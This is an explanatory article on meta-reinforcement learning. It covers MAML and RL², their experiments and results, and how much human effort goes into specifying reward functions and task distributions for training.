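# Meta-reinforcement learning and the cost of specifying rewards for its training tasks

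## What meta-reinforcement learning is and what people must specify for it

Meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) is a set of machine-learning methods that train an agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little experience. It builds on reinforcement learning (RL), in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a numerical reward. Most of the literature was published after 2016, and the practical uses so far are mostly modest robotics problems such as walking and handling objects.

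Meta-RL is appealing because it lets an agent learn new tasks from less data. Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, give a toy example in which an agent must find a goal somewhere on a circle around its starting point. A standard RL algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of interactions to learn one such goal, while an agent already trained on many goals on the same circle needs only a handful of attempts.

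That saving requires human work, because somebody must choose the training tasks and define what counts as doing well in each. The question is whether, with this work included, people have less to specify than they would without meta-training.

### One task, many tasks and two loops

Researchers usually describe an RL problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states $\mathcal{S}$, a set of actions $\mathcal{A}$, the probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$, a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a horizon $T$, which sets the length of one attempt, or episode. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The return of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards, $G=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t$, and an RL algorithm searches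 for the policy with the highest expected return.

Most of these components describe how the environment works, but the reward function specifies what a person wants the agent to do. In standard RL, a person writes that function.

Beck and colleagues use a robot cook as their running example, which they call aspirational. The robot has to work in a customer's kitchen it has never been trained in, where the pots and spices could be in any cabinet or on any shelf. Training it from scratch there would take too long and might be dangerous, since an untrained agent acts more or less at random. The maker could train the robot in one kitchen and fine-tune it in the customer's, but the initial training would not take the later fine-tuning into account. Meta-RL would instead train the robot across many kitchens, with the explicit aim of making it adapt quickly to a new one.

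Each kitchen, together with a reward function, is called a task, and a task is an MDP. The training tasks are drawn from a task distribution, $p(\mathcal{M})$. They normally share their states and actions and differ in dynamics, rewards or starting states. *METTA* (2026), a recent paper on memory in meta-RL agents, describes the problem in nearly the same words. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) writes a task as a pair of parameters, one for the environment's dynamics and one for the objective. This split is useful because the two parts take people very different amounts of work.

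An RL algorithm is itself a function: data from a task goes in and a policy comes out. Normally people design that function. Meta-RL learns it, or part of it, and calls the learned function $f_\theta$ the inner loop. Meta-training draws a task from $p(\mathcal{M})$, runs the inner loop on it for a trial of $H$ episodes, and measures the returns of the policies that result. The outer loop then adjusts the meta-parameters $\theta$ so that the inner loop does better on later draws. Over many draws this maximizes

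$$J(\theta)=\sum_{m} p(m)\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,G_{K+1}+G_{K+2}+\dots+G_{H}\;\big|\;m,\theta\,\big],$$

where $m$ runs over the tasks, $p(m)$ is the probability of drawing task $m$, $G_h$ is the return of the $h$-th episode in a trial, and $K$ is the number of free episodes before returns start to count. In words, the objective is the expected return after (or during) adaptation, averaged over tasks. The choice of $K$ changes what the agent learns to do. With free episodes the cook can open every drawer before it starts on a meal. With $K=0$ it had better look for the pans while the water boils.

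Two algorithms, MAML and RL², recur throughout the literature. MAML learns initial network weights that can be adapted to a new task with a few steps of ordinary RL. RL² trains a recurrent network that uses its memory to adapt.

### In what sense the result is a prior

The survey *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes meta-training as providing "a meaningful prior" for learning each new task. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability assigned to each hypothesis before seeing any data. The term is close to literal for agents with memory, as *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains for the simpler problem of predicting a sequence.

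Suppose training draws a task $m$ with probability $p(m)$ and then draws data $x$ from that task. A network that minimizes its average prediction loss over such draws approaches the mixture $\sum_m p(m)\,p(x\mid m)$. A mixture may sound like a bland average over tasks, but it adapts. Once some data has come in, its next prediction is

$$p(x_t\mid x_{<t})=\sum_m p(m\mid x_{<t})\,p(x_t\mid m,x_{<t}),$$

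so that each task's prediction counts in proportion to how well the task fits the data so far. Nobody programs Bayes' rule into the network. The training samples already arrive in the right proportions, and fitting them is enough. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) gives the conditions: the network must be expressive enough and the training must fully converge. Real training runs meet these only approximately.

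Exact Bayesian inference over tasks is often intractable, and repeating it for every new task would take a lot of computation. Meta-training amortizes the inference by doing a large amount of computation once, after which the network only has to be run forward to behave as if it performed the inference. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) calls the result amortized Bayesian inference. *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence* (2020) points out that in MAML the prior is instead in the initial weights.

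The mathematics also shows why the choice of training tasks matters so much. If the true task is $m^*$, the mixture contains it with weight $p(m^*)$, and it follows that

$$-\log_2 p(x_{1:t})+\log_2 p(x_{1:t}\mid m^*)\;\le\;\log_2\frac{1}{p(m^*)}.$$

The left side is the extra loss, in bits, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start. A task that made up an eighth of the training distribution adds at most 3 bits of loss in total, and one that made up a thousandth adds at most about 10. If the distribution left the task out, $p(m^*)$ is zero and there is no guarantee. Acting is harder than predicting, since an agent must collect its own data, but performance seems to depend on the training distribution in the same way. According to Beck and colleagues, the task distribution determines what bias the agent can learn, and the algorithm determines how well it learns that bias.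 The agent only sees samples, so no one has to write the prior as a formula, but someone does have to choose where the samples come from.

### Where the human work goes

According to Beck and colleagues, meta-RL shifts human effort from designing RL algorithms to developing training environments and parameterizing whatever the agent is to learn. Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues (2018) likewise write in *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* that meta-RL "shifts the human burden from algorithm to task design", and they call specifying a task distribution tedious.

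Replacing algorithm design with task design can leave most teams with more work. A few researchers design an RL algorithm and everyone else downloads it, but each team has to design tasks for each new domain. The maker of the robot cook would probably never have invented its own RL algorithm, but it has to build the kitchens and define good cooking.

Grigsby and colleagues observe that environments are becoming easier to create, thanks to fast simulators, code-writing language models and world models that generate a scene from a prompt. Reward functions remain hard to design at scale, and an imperfect one can fail once an agent optimizes hard against it. For example, it may soon be easy to generate a thousand simulated kitchens but still hard to anticipate everything customers will want done in them.

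Beck and colleagues think meta-training is worthwhile where adaptation is often needed, because the resources it takes are then small relative to how much it is used, and where exploring on the job is dangerous or very expensive. Their argument is sound within its scope, but it mainly concerns data. The hours people spend writing and checking rewards need a separate break-even calculation, which may give a different result.

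### What "a reward for every training task" can mean

Standard meta-training does need a reward for every training task. How much work that implies depends on what one counts.

In the circle example, a person writes one function, such as minus the distance to the goal, and leaves the goal's position unspecified. This is one authored reward function. A random number generator then picks goal positions, each of which defines a sampled task, so a million tasks require no more writing than ten. At each training step, the computer evaluates the function and gives the learner the resulting number, which is a reward label. For illustration, 1,000 sampled goals with 20 episodes each and 100 steps per episode would produce two million labels, all from a single line of code.

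So the number of training tasks is a poor guide to human effort, and the number of labels is a worse one when a program computes them. If a person had to taste the dishes and grade the cook, labeling would take most of the human effort, and producing two million labels would be infeasible.

A reward template covers only tasks that differ in its parameters. Beck and colleagues note that many meta-RL methods train on narrow task distributions, in which a few parameters vary, and that what an agent learns there helps little with entirely new behavior. In their example, tasks that move an object to different goals differ only in parameters, while picking up an object and opening a window are different kinds of task. Changing the parameter in a distance function cannot turn a reward for one into a reward for the other, so someone has to write another reward.

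Conversely, a wide task distribution may need very few hand-written reward functions. If the kitchens all differ in layout but every customer wants the same soup, one reward function covers them all. The work of specifying rewards grows much more with the variety of goals than with the variety of environments.

### Saving experience and saving specification

A standard meta-RL agent still needs rewards when it meets a new task. The reward function is one of the unknowns, so at every step the inner loop takes in the reward just earned, along with the state and the previous action. A robot cook that adapts in five episodes instead of five thousand still needs someone or something to score those five. Gupta and colleagues' method does without human-designed rewards in meta-training, but a user still supplies a reward function at meta-test.

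With ordinary RL, people write one reward function for the new task. With standard meta-RL, they write that one plus the rewards for the training tasks, so specification takes more effort, however much experience the agent saves. An existing template that fits the new task would help, but it would help ordinary RL just as much. If the training rewards are easy to write, the extra effort is small, but meta-RL still requires more specification than ordinary RL.

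Meta-reinforcement learning saves people work overall only if the new task takes less work to specify. That could happen if the prior lets the agent learn from less informative feedback. An agent that learns from scratch often needs a dense reward, which guides it at most steps and takes care to design, but a meta-trained agent might need only a sparse reward that arrives only on success. Fast adaptation may also help indirectly, because people seldom get a reward function right the first time, and an agent that adapts within minutes lets them see sooner what is wrong with it.

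Methods differ in how much feedback each phase requires. Beck and colleagues classify them on this basis, and the table condenses their scheme, using the robot cook as an example.

| Setting | In meta-training | On the new task | The robot cook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard meta-RL | Rewards | Rewards | Training kitchens and the customer's kitchen all return scores |
| Unsupervised meta-RL | No rewards | Rewards | The maker trains without knowing what customers will want, and each customer supplies a reward |
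| Sparse rewards at meta-test | Rewards, dense or sparse | Sparse rewards | At home the only signal is a finished meal |
| No rewards at meta-test | Rewards | None | Lab kitchens have costly sensors for scratches and water damage, and homes do not |
| Meta-RL via imitation | Expert supervision | Rewards | Human cooks provide demonstrations for training |
| Meta-imitation learning | Demonstrations | Demonstrations | The customer shows the robot the dish |

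Every training task therefore needs a reward in the standard setting, which most of the few-shot literature uses, but not in several other settings. An agent can do without rewards at meta-test only when it can identify the task from something else, and in the work that Beck and colleagues describe, only the dynamics vary between tasks. Meta-imitation learning is strictly a neighboring field, because its inner loop is not an RL algorithm.

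To compare how much people must specify for different systems, we need to know how many reward functions people wrote, how many tasks they sampled from them, who chose the task distribution, and what feedback a new task still requires. For the agent on the circle, people wrote one reward function and can sample any number of goals. The researchers chose the distribution when they picked the circle, and the agent still needs further values of the same reward for each new goal.

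## MAML: a learned starting point from one reward template

*Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (Finn, Abbeel and Levine, 2017) introduced MAML. The agent in its first RL experiment, a simulated point looking for a goal somewhere in a square, closely resembles the agent on the circle. MAML keeps ordinary gradient descent as its inner loop and learns only the starting weights. "Model-agnostic" means the method works with any model that gradient descent can train, including image classifiers.

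The rewards for these experiments are close to the easiest to write, because one formula with a blank in it covers a whole family of tasks, as it did on the circle.

### The algorithm, and where it needs a reward

The policy $\pi_\theta$ is a neural network with weights $\theta$. Its loss on task $i$ is minus the expected return,

$$\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

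so a lower loss means more reward. Meta-training starts from random weights and repeats five steps:

1. Draw a batch of tasks from the task distribution.
2. Run the current policy in each task for several episodes, and record the states, actions and rewards.
3. Use those rewards to estimate the gradient of the loss, and take one step of size $\alpha$. This is the inner loop, and it gives each task its own adapted weights:
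$$\theta_i'=\theta-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta).$$
4. Run each adapted policy in its own task, and record new episodes.
5. Use the new rewards to update the shared starting weights with a step of size $\beta$. This is the outer loop:
$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\beta\,\nabla_\theta\sum_i\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i').$$

Meta-training therefore uses rewards in steps 3 and 5. On a new task, the agent goes through only steps 2 and 3, but it still needs rewards for step 3.

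The gradient in step 3 is a policy gradient, which makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it. Computing it doesn't require the derivative of the reward function, so the reward function can be any program that returns a number. It does require episodes from the policy being updated, which is why step 4 collects new ones.

Step 5 is the unusual one. It measures the loss at the adapted weights $\theta_i'$ but changes the starting weights $\theta$, so it has to differentiate through the inner step. By the chain rule,

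$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i')=\big(I-\alpha\nabla^2_\theta\mathcal{L}_i(\theta)\big)\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i').$$

The factor in brackets measures how the adapted weights would change if the starting weights changed slightly. It contains second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. When Finn and colleagues left them out on an image-classification benchmark, accuracy hardly changed and the network computation ran about a third faster.

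In RL, unlike in supervised learning, the episodes in step 2 depend on $\theta$, because a different starting policy would have explored differently. Stadie, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that MAML's gradient leaves out this dependence. Their variant, E-MAML, adds a term that credits the actions in the first episodes with the rewards earned after the update. E-MAML learned faster than MAML on a grid world they built for the purpose, though MAML eventually reached a comparable score. The added term reuses rewards already collected, so the person who writes the rewards has no extra work.

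### A worked example with one weight

Suppose the network is a single number $\theta$, and each task has a goal $g$ and loss $\tfrac12(\theta-g)^2$. The gradient is $\theta-g$, so an inner step of size 0.5 moves $\theta$ halfway to the goal, to $\theta'=(\theta+g)/2$. This reduces the loss by three quarters, to $\tfrac18(\theta-g)^2$.

If the training goals are −1 and 3 and the start is $\theta=5$, the inner steps lead to 2 and 4, where the remaining losses are 4.5 and 0.5. The outer loop then uses the slope of each remaining loss with respect to the start. For goal $g$ this slope is $(\theta-g)/4$, which gives 1.5 and 0.5, or 2 in total. With $\beta=0.5$, the start moves from 5 to 4, then to 3.25, and eventually converges to 1, where the two slopes cancel.

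So the best starting point is 1. From there, a new goal of 2 begins with a loss of 0.5, and one step reduces it to 0.125. A new goal of 9 begins with a loss of 32, and one step reduces it to 8. The update rule is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from where the person put the training goals. If they had picked 7 and 11, the best starting point would have been 9, and the goal of 9 would have begun with a loss of 0.

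Each further step quarters the loss, so three more would bring the loss for the goal of 9 down to 0.125 as well. But in RL every step needs new episodes with new rewards, so adapting to the new task takes more feedback if the training tasks were poorly chosen.

The starting point in this example also acts as a prior. The halfway point $(\theta+g)/2$ is exactly the Bayesian estimate from one noisy observation $g$ under a normal prior centered on $\theta$ with the same variance as the noise. *Recasting Gradient-Based Meta-Learning as Hierarchical Bayes* (Grant, Finn and colleagues, 2018) covers the general case, reformulating MAML as approximate inference in a model where tasks share parameters.

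This example doesn't distinguish MAML from ordinary joint training, because minimizing the average loss over both goals, with no inner step, also gives 1. In *How Does the Task Landscape Affect MAML Performance?*, Collins, Mokhtari and Shakkottai (2020) proved that, for linear regression, MAML gains substantially over joint training only if two conditions hold. Some tasks must be harder than others, meaning that gradient descent converges on them more slowly, and the best solutions of the hard tasks must lie close together and far from those of the easy tasks.

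Doubling the loss for the goal of −1, to $(\theta+1)^2$, reproduces the effect in the example. A step of 0.5 now lands exactly on −1 from anywhere, so MAML can start at 3, the other goal, and both losses are zero after one step. Joint training instead settles at one third, closer to −1, and the loss for the goal of 3 is still about 0.89 after one step. MAML does better here because it places the start near the goal that is harder to reach in one step.

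### The experiments of 2017

Finn and colleagues trained a small policy network, with two hidden layers of 100 units each, to do well after a single inner step. They built their task families from three reward formulas.

| Task family | Reward at each step | What the sampler draws |
|---|---|---|
| Point in a square | Minus the squared distance to the goal | A goal position in a unit square |
| Cheetah at a set speed | Minus the gap between actual and goal speed | A speed from 0 to 2 |
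| Ant at a set speed | The same, plus a bonus | A speed from 0 to 3 |
| Cheetah or ant in a set direction | Speed in the chosen direction | Forward or backward |

The cheetah and the ant are simulated robots. The cheetah runs in a plane, and the ant has four legs and moves in three dimensions. For comparison, the researchers pretrained one policy on all the tasks together and then fine-tuned it, trained a second from random weights, and gave a third, the "oracle", the goal as an extra input. They regarded the oracle's performance as an upper bound.

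For the point in the square, MAML's average return was −40.4 before any update, −11.7 after one gradient step and −3.3 after two. A third step added almost nothing. For the cheetah that had to run forward or backward, the return rose from −50.7 to 293.2 after one step and reached 315.7 after three. The poor start is expected, because before the update the cheetah cannot tell which direction will earn a reward.

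The pretrained policy adapted much more slowly, and in some cases it did worse than random weights. Finn and colleagues explain that the tasks require different outputs for the same input, so joint training learns something like the average. Averaging "run forward" and "run backward" does not give a useful gait. They also tried keeping the weights fixed and adapting only a small vector of extra inputs. This worked about as well as MAML on the point agent, but on the cheetah the return stayed near −40 regardless of the number of adaptation steps.

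These 2017 results established the method, but on an easy benchmark. Stadie and colleagues note that a policy can learn the half-cheetah in a few gradient steps from a random start and that a linear policy can solve it, and they advise researchers to "Stop using half-cheetah." Later methods also outperform MAML there. According to *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, MAML averages a return of about −150 on the cheetah speed task, while agents with memory get about −25 from the first episode. On speeds outside the training range, MAML falls to between −400 and −500. The survey attributes part of the weakness to MAML's assumption that the best weights for all the tasks lie close enough together for a few gradient steps to reach each of them from one point, which is a strong assumption for a network with thousands of weights.

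Averages can also hide tasks on which adaptation hurts performance. Deleu and Bengio (2018), in *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, repeated the speed experiments and examined each goal speed separately. The gradient step made the policy significantly worse for goals between 0.6 and 1.1 on the cheetah, and between 0.6 and 1.6 on the ant. Both intervals lie within the training range, roughly where the starting policy already performed best.

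This fits the worked example, where a new goal of exactly 1 leaves no loss to remove, so a noisy gradient estimated from 20 episodes can only push the weights away from that goal. MAML's objective does not prevent this, because it scores the adapted policy without comparing it with the policy before the update. Deleu and Bengio tried adding a constraint that adaptation should improve performance on every task with high probability, but it did little to reduce the problem in early experiments. Without a guarantee that adaptation helps, a cautious user would have to run and score both policies on the new task, which takes more rewards.

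### What the template saves, and for whom

In the cheetah speed experiment, each round of meta-training used 40 tasks, with 20 episodes per gradient step and 200 steps per episode. Over the maximum of 500 rounds, this comes to 20,000 sampled tasks and 80 million reward labels for the inner steps alone. All of these labels come from one handwritten reward formula in which only the target speed changes. The experiment with two running directions required even less specification, because its thousands of draws produce only two different tasks.

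For the ant at a set speed, Finn and colleagues added a positive bonus to the formula at every time step "to prevent the ant from ending the episode". Without the bonus, every step earns zero or less, so an ant can stop losing points by falling over early. Someone had to notice and fix this, but only once, because the fix covered every speed from 0 to 3. When each training task has its own reward function, as in the manipulation tasks of Meta-World, each function can have its own mistakes.

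Meta-training added very little reward-writing here, but saved none. A user who wants the cheetah to run at a speed of 1.3 puts that number into the same reward formula with or without MAML, and only the amount of simulated experience differs.

A program that computes these rewards must already contain the goal speed, so the user could give that number to the policy as an input. The oracle does this and needs no rewards on the new task. Adapting from rewards makes sense only when somebody can score the behavior but cannot state the goal. For instance, a customer might recognize a comfortable walking speed without knowing the figure. The template doesn't help in that case, because nobody can fill in the goal speed, and the customer has to provide the scores. One gradient step on the cheetah used 4,000 reward labels. At one label per second, the customer would need more than an hour to convey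 a single number.

MAML's inner step might work with fewer or less frequent reward labels, though it was not designed to. The 2017 experiments provide no evidence that it would, because a program scored every step both in training and on the new task.

### Choosing the range of goals

A person still has to choose the range of values that can fill the template's blank. Mehta, Deleu and colleagues (2020), in *Curriculum in Gradient-Based Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, observed that experimenters often pick this range by hand with the target task in mind. As far as they knew, nobody had studied the effect of this choice in meta-RL.

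They kept the point-in-a-square task and the settings of the original MAML experiment, and changed only the size of the square that training goals came from. They tested the policy after one gradient step on a grid of goals with coordinates from −2 to 2, with five training runs per setting. All five runs converged with the standard square, where each coordinate lies between −0.5 and 0.5. Three converged with a range of ±0.3, two with ±1, and one with ±2. The ±2 range covers the entire test grid, so unfamiliar goals cannot explain all the failures. MAML failed to learn the wider family of tasks, even though these tasks are among the simplest in the field.

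With only five runs per setting, the gap between five and three could be luck, though the gap between five and one is harder to dismiss. The settings also came from experiments on the standard square, and other squares might have worked with some retuning. In addition, Mehta and colleagues tested the final policy after 200 rounds, whereas Finn and colleagues had kept the best policy from up to 500. The study still supports the conclusion that a recipe that works for one range may stop working when someone edits a single number. Checking the new range takes several training runs and someone to look at them, even though the edit itself takes seconds.

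In a harder version, however, where the ant has to walk to a goal, performance stayed stable whatever range the researchers trained on. They suspect this was because of the reward, which combines distance to the goal with penalties for control effort and contact forces and a bonus for surviving. They did not test this by removing the extra terms. If they are right, a more carefully written reward makes the choice of range matter somewhat less, and the two kinds of human work can partly replace each other.

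The results were stranger for a simulated humanoid that had to run in a given direction. An agent trained on directions from 0 to 180 degrees had an average return of 221 when asked to run at 30 degrees. An agent trained on 180 to 360 degrees got only 81 when asked to run at 330 degrees, although the two setups are mirror images and should give similar results. Some of the difference is noise, since the spread between runs was very large (about 92 either way for the first figure). But that much noise also makes it hard to judge whether a task distribution is a good one.

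The speed tasks had a simpler flaw. A goal speed of zero is easy because the ant only has to stand still, and learning curves rose steadily only for goals near zero. At higher speeds, the curves stagnated or even fell. Averaging over the full range of goal speeds, from 0 to 3, hides this difference, which Mehta and colleagues call a fundamental flaw in the benchmark's design. The benchmark's designers presumably did not intend the easiest tasks to dominate the score.

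Their remedy, Meta-ADR, lets a program choose which tasks to practice. It trains a classifier to distinguish episodes before adaptation from episodes after it, and steers training toward tasks where the classifier succeeds, without needing additional episodes. It made MAML much more stable on the point in the square but made little difference on the ant. Lin, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, went further and trained on whichever task in the family the current agent handled worst. Both methods automatically decide how often to practice each task. A person still has to define the family of tasks, since Meta-ADR can only propose goals within the range it receives, and Lin and colleagues' method only looks for the worst case within a given family.

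### Fewer tasks, or better-aimed ones

If some training tasks matter more than others, it may be possible to train without the rest. Zhan, Toso and Anderson (2025), in *Coreset-Based Task Selection for Sample-Efficient Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, start with a large pool of tasks and estimate the direction in which each task would move the starting weights. Tasks with nearly the same direction are redundant. A greedy procedure picks a small subset whose directions cover the whole pool as well as possible, and weights each chosen task by the number of pool tasks it represents. MAML then trains only on this subset.

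They kept 200 of 800 tasks for two simulated systems, a pole balanced on a cart and a one-legged hopper, and 320 of 1,600 for a two-legged walker. Learning was about four times as fast as with ordinary MAML. The hopper reached a reward of 120 after about 60 iterations, while ordinary MAML needed about 200 iterations to reach roughly 90. Each iteration took slightly longer (3.72 seconds against 3.35), so the hopper's speedup in running time is closer to threefold. In a separate test on a classical control problem, training on a random subset of the tasks worked no better than training on all of them, which suggests that choosing the right tasks matters more than having fewer.

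Leaving out 600 of the tasks does not reduce the work of writing rewards, because the tasks differ in masses, lengths and friction, which a program can sample freely. The method would not help much with hand-written rewards either, because all 800 would have to be written before it could query them and decide which tasks to drop. Zhan and colleagues' analysis also shows that a small subset works only when many tasks are similar. If the tasks are very different, training on a small subset may not converge. The tasks that take a lot of work to specify are mostly those that differ in kind, so the method could leave out the fewest of them.

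*Directed-MAML* (Zhang, Yan and Liu, 2025) keeps all the tasks and adds one. Before each round of MAML, the algorithm takes an ordinary gradient step on a "medium" task, whose parameter is the average over the distribution. If gravity varies between 5 and 15, the medium task has a gravity of 10. The idea is that the best starting point probably lies near the best policy for the average task, and a plain gradient step moves toward that policy with less computation than one that differentiates through adaptation.

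On a simulated moon landing with varying gravity, Directed-MAML converged in 0.22 hours against 0.39 for MAML, or 1.77 times as fast, although each round took a little longer. In some experiments the training curves fluctuate after convergence, which the researchers attribute to the extra step. The saving is again only in computation. The tasks vary in gravity, or in another experiment in the speed of a second car, and neither variation required anyone to write a new reward.

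The one-weight example shows when the shortcut should work. With training goals of −1 and 3, the medium task has a goal of 1, which is the best start. In the version where one task is much easier, the best start is 3, and a step toward 1 leads away from it. For the cheetah that must run either forward or backward, averaging the two directions leaves no direction to run in. Zhang and colleagues assume that training draws the parameter uniformly from its range, and they leave more diverse or less orderly task families to future work.

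## RL²: a learned learner whose prior is its training distribution

MAML learns the starting weights for gradient descent, an update rule designed by people. RL² learns the update rule as well. Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, trained a recurrent neural network whose memory acts as the learning algorithm. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, developed nearly the same method in parallel. RL² is short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow learning is the outer loop, and the fast learning is the inner loop, which runs entirely in the network's memory.

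### Learning in memory

A recurrent network carries a vector of numbers, its hidden state $h$, from one time step to the next. The RL² network receives the current state of the environment, its own previous action, the reward that action earned, and a flag $d$ that marks the end of an episode:

$$h_t=g_\theta(h_{t-1},\,s_t,\,a_{t-1},\,r_{t-1},\,d_{t-1}),\qquad a_t\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid h_t).$$

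Meta-training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a task and set the hidden state to its initial value.
2. Run several episodes in that task. The environment starts over after each episode, but the hidden state carries on.
3. Erase the hidden state at the end of the trial and draw another task.
4. After a batch of trials, use an ordinary RL algorithm to change the weights $\theta$ so that the total reward over a whole trial goes up.

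On a new task the weights stay fixed and only the hidden state changes.

The agent learns to explore without being programmed to. An action that yields no immediate reward but reveals where the goal is will raise the rewards of later episodes in the same trial, so step 4 makes that action more likely. Because one set of weights has to serve every task, the network can only do well by using the history to infer which task it is in.

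During meta-training, the reward is both an input to the network and the training signal for the outer loop. On a new task it is only an input, but the agent still needs it. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward input and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance on all their bandit tasks.

Because the reward is an input, a new task also has to use the same reward format as the training tasks. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent has five pulls on a machine with eleven arms. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays between 0.1 and 1 and indicates the best arm, so 0.2 means arm 2. The agent learned to pull the eleventh arm once and then the best arm four times, which yields 20.55 on average, compared with 11 for trying the first ten arms one by one. But if a user rescaled the payouts, 0.2 would no longer mean arm 2, and the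 network would have no way to detect the change.

### Bandits, random MDPs and mazes

The machine with eleven arms is a multi-armed bandit, a decision problem that has no states and consists only of choosing among arms with unknown payouts. The difficulty is deciding when to stop trying arms and settle on one. Duan and colleagues used bandits in which each arm pays 1 with a fixed probability and 0 otherwise. For every new task, a program drew those probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1.

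They compared RL² with hand-designed bandit algorithms, including Thompson sampling and the Gittins index. Thompson sampling draws one guess about all the arms from its current beliefs and pulls the arm that is best under that guess. The Gittins index scores each arm by its expected payout plus the value of learning more about it, and is optimal when the problem never ends and later rewards are discounted.

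The second family consisted of random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and episodes of 10 steps. The table gives the average total reward for some of the settings. For the MDPs, the Thompson column gives results for the extension of Thompson sampling to problems with states.

| Problem | Random actions | Thompson sampling | Best hand-designed method | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 10 pulls | 5.0 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
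| 10 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |
| Random MDP, 10 episodes | 100.1 | 138.1 | 150.2 | 156.2 |
| Random MDP, 100 episodes | 999.4 | 1939.5 | 1973.9 | 1913.7 |

RL² does best on short trials, whereas most of the other algorithms were designed for long runs. Ten episodes in a random MDP give 100 steps for 50 state-action pairs, or about two tries each, which is too few to estimate how the environment works. Duan and colleagues think RL² outperforms them on short trials because it learned to stop exploring sooner.

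RL² falls behind on long trials. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the Gittins index on the problem with 50 arms and 500 pulls, and it performed as well as the index. So the network could represent a better strategy, but the outer loop had not found it.

In the third experiment, the agent navigated a maze that it saw only as images. The reward was +1 for reaching the target, −0.001 for hitting a wall, and −0.04 for each time step. The agent trained on 1,000 random combinations of layout and target, with two episodes in each, and was tested on 1,000 new ones. On the test mazes, successful runs took an average of 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, when the agent could go back to a target it had already found. On mazes larger than those it had trained on, the average fell from 180.1 steps to 151.8.

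These figures come from the best of several training runs, and the runs differed greatly depending on the network's random initial weights. Even the best agent sometimes forgot where the target was and searched again. Wang and colleagues also found training unreliable on a task adapted from a classic experiment on monkeys, in which one of two unfamiliar pictures always earns a reward and the other never does. Successful agents picked the right picture from the second trial onward, even with pictures they had never seen, but only 43% of training runs with the better of two network designs produced such an agent.

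### The sampler is the specification

For the bandits and the random MDPs, a program sampled the payout rates and rewards were then drawn at random, so nobody wrote a reward function in the usual sense. One sentence can specify the whole bandit family: each arm's rate is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The maze required three reward values and a program to generate layouts.

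That leaves the sampling distribution as the main thing people specified. Duan and colleagues call it "the prior that we would like to distill into the agent". Even a uniform distribution builds in strong expectations. With 50 arms, the best one yields an average reward of about 0.98. If the arms were headlines and the best of them attracted 5% of readers, an agent trained on the uniform distribution would keep abandoning it to look for a far better one, because one almost always existed in training.

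RL² needed no less specification than its competitors here. Duan and colleagues gave Thompson sampling and the Gittins index the true distribution as a formula, and gave RL² samples from it. A person had to choose the distribution in both cases. RL² does save people from having to derive an algorithm. Wang and colleagues point out that standard bandit algorithms do poorly when the arms' payouts are correlated, and that tailoring one to a particular correlation typically takes extensive analysis. RL² only needs samples with that correlation.

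Samples are also more practical than formulas because they can come from records. A company with data on thousands of past bandit problems could train on those without anyone describing their distribution.

### Beliefs about the task

The mixture formula for prediction has a counterpart for acting. If the agent does not know which task $m$ it is in, it can keep a belief $b_t(m)$, the probability of each task given everything so far. The belief starts as the task distribution, $b_0(m)=p(m)$, and Bayes' rule updates it after each step:

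$$b_{t+1}(m)\;\propto\;b_t(m)\;P_m(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\;p_m(r_t\mid s_t,a_t).$$

Here $P_m$ and $p_m$ are the probabilities of the next state and of the reward in task $m$. The pair $(s_t,b_t)$ contains everything relevant to the next decision, so it can serve as the state of a larger MDP. Researchers call this a Bayes-adaptive MDP and its best policy Bayes-optimal. This policy explores exactly as much as is worthwhile under the prior, because it accounts for how each action will change the belief.

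For example, suppose a bandit has two arms. One is known to give a reward of 0.5 every time. The other gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability, and the belief about that probability is a Beta($\alpha,\beta$) distribution, whose mean is $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$. A success adds 1 to $\alpha$ and a failure adds 1 to $\beta$. Beta(1,1) is the uniform distribution, with a mean of 0.5.

With two pulls left, taking the safe arm twice yields 1. Pulling the unknown arm first yields 0.5 on average, the same as one safe pull, but the agent can use the result to choose its second pull. After a success, its estimate for the unknown arm rises to 2/3 and it stays with that arm. After a failure, it switches to the safe arm. The second pull then yields $\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12\approx0.58$ on average, for a total of about 1.08, so exploring adds about 0.08.

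Computing such values exactly is feasible only for small problems. Ortega and colleagues argued that meta-training can approximate the solution, as it does for prediction. In the bandit problem, the network's memory would need to hold only the number of successes and failures for each arm.

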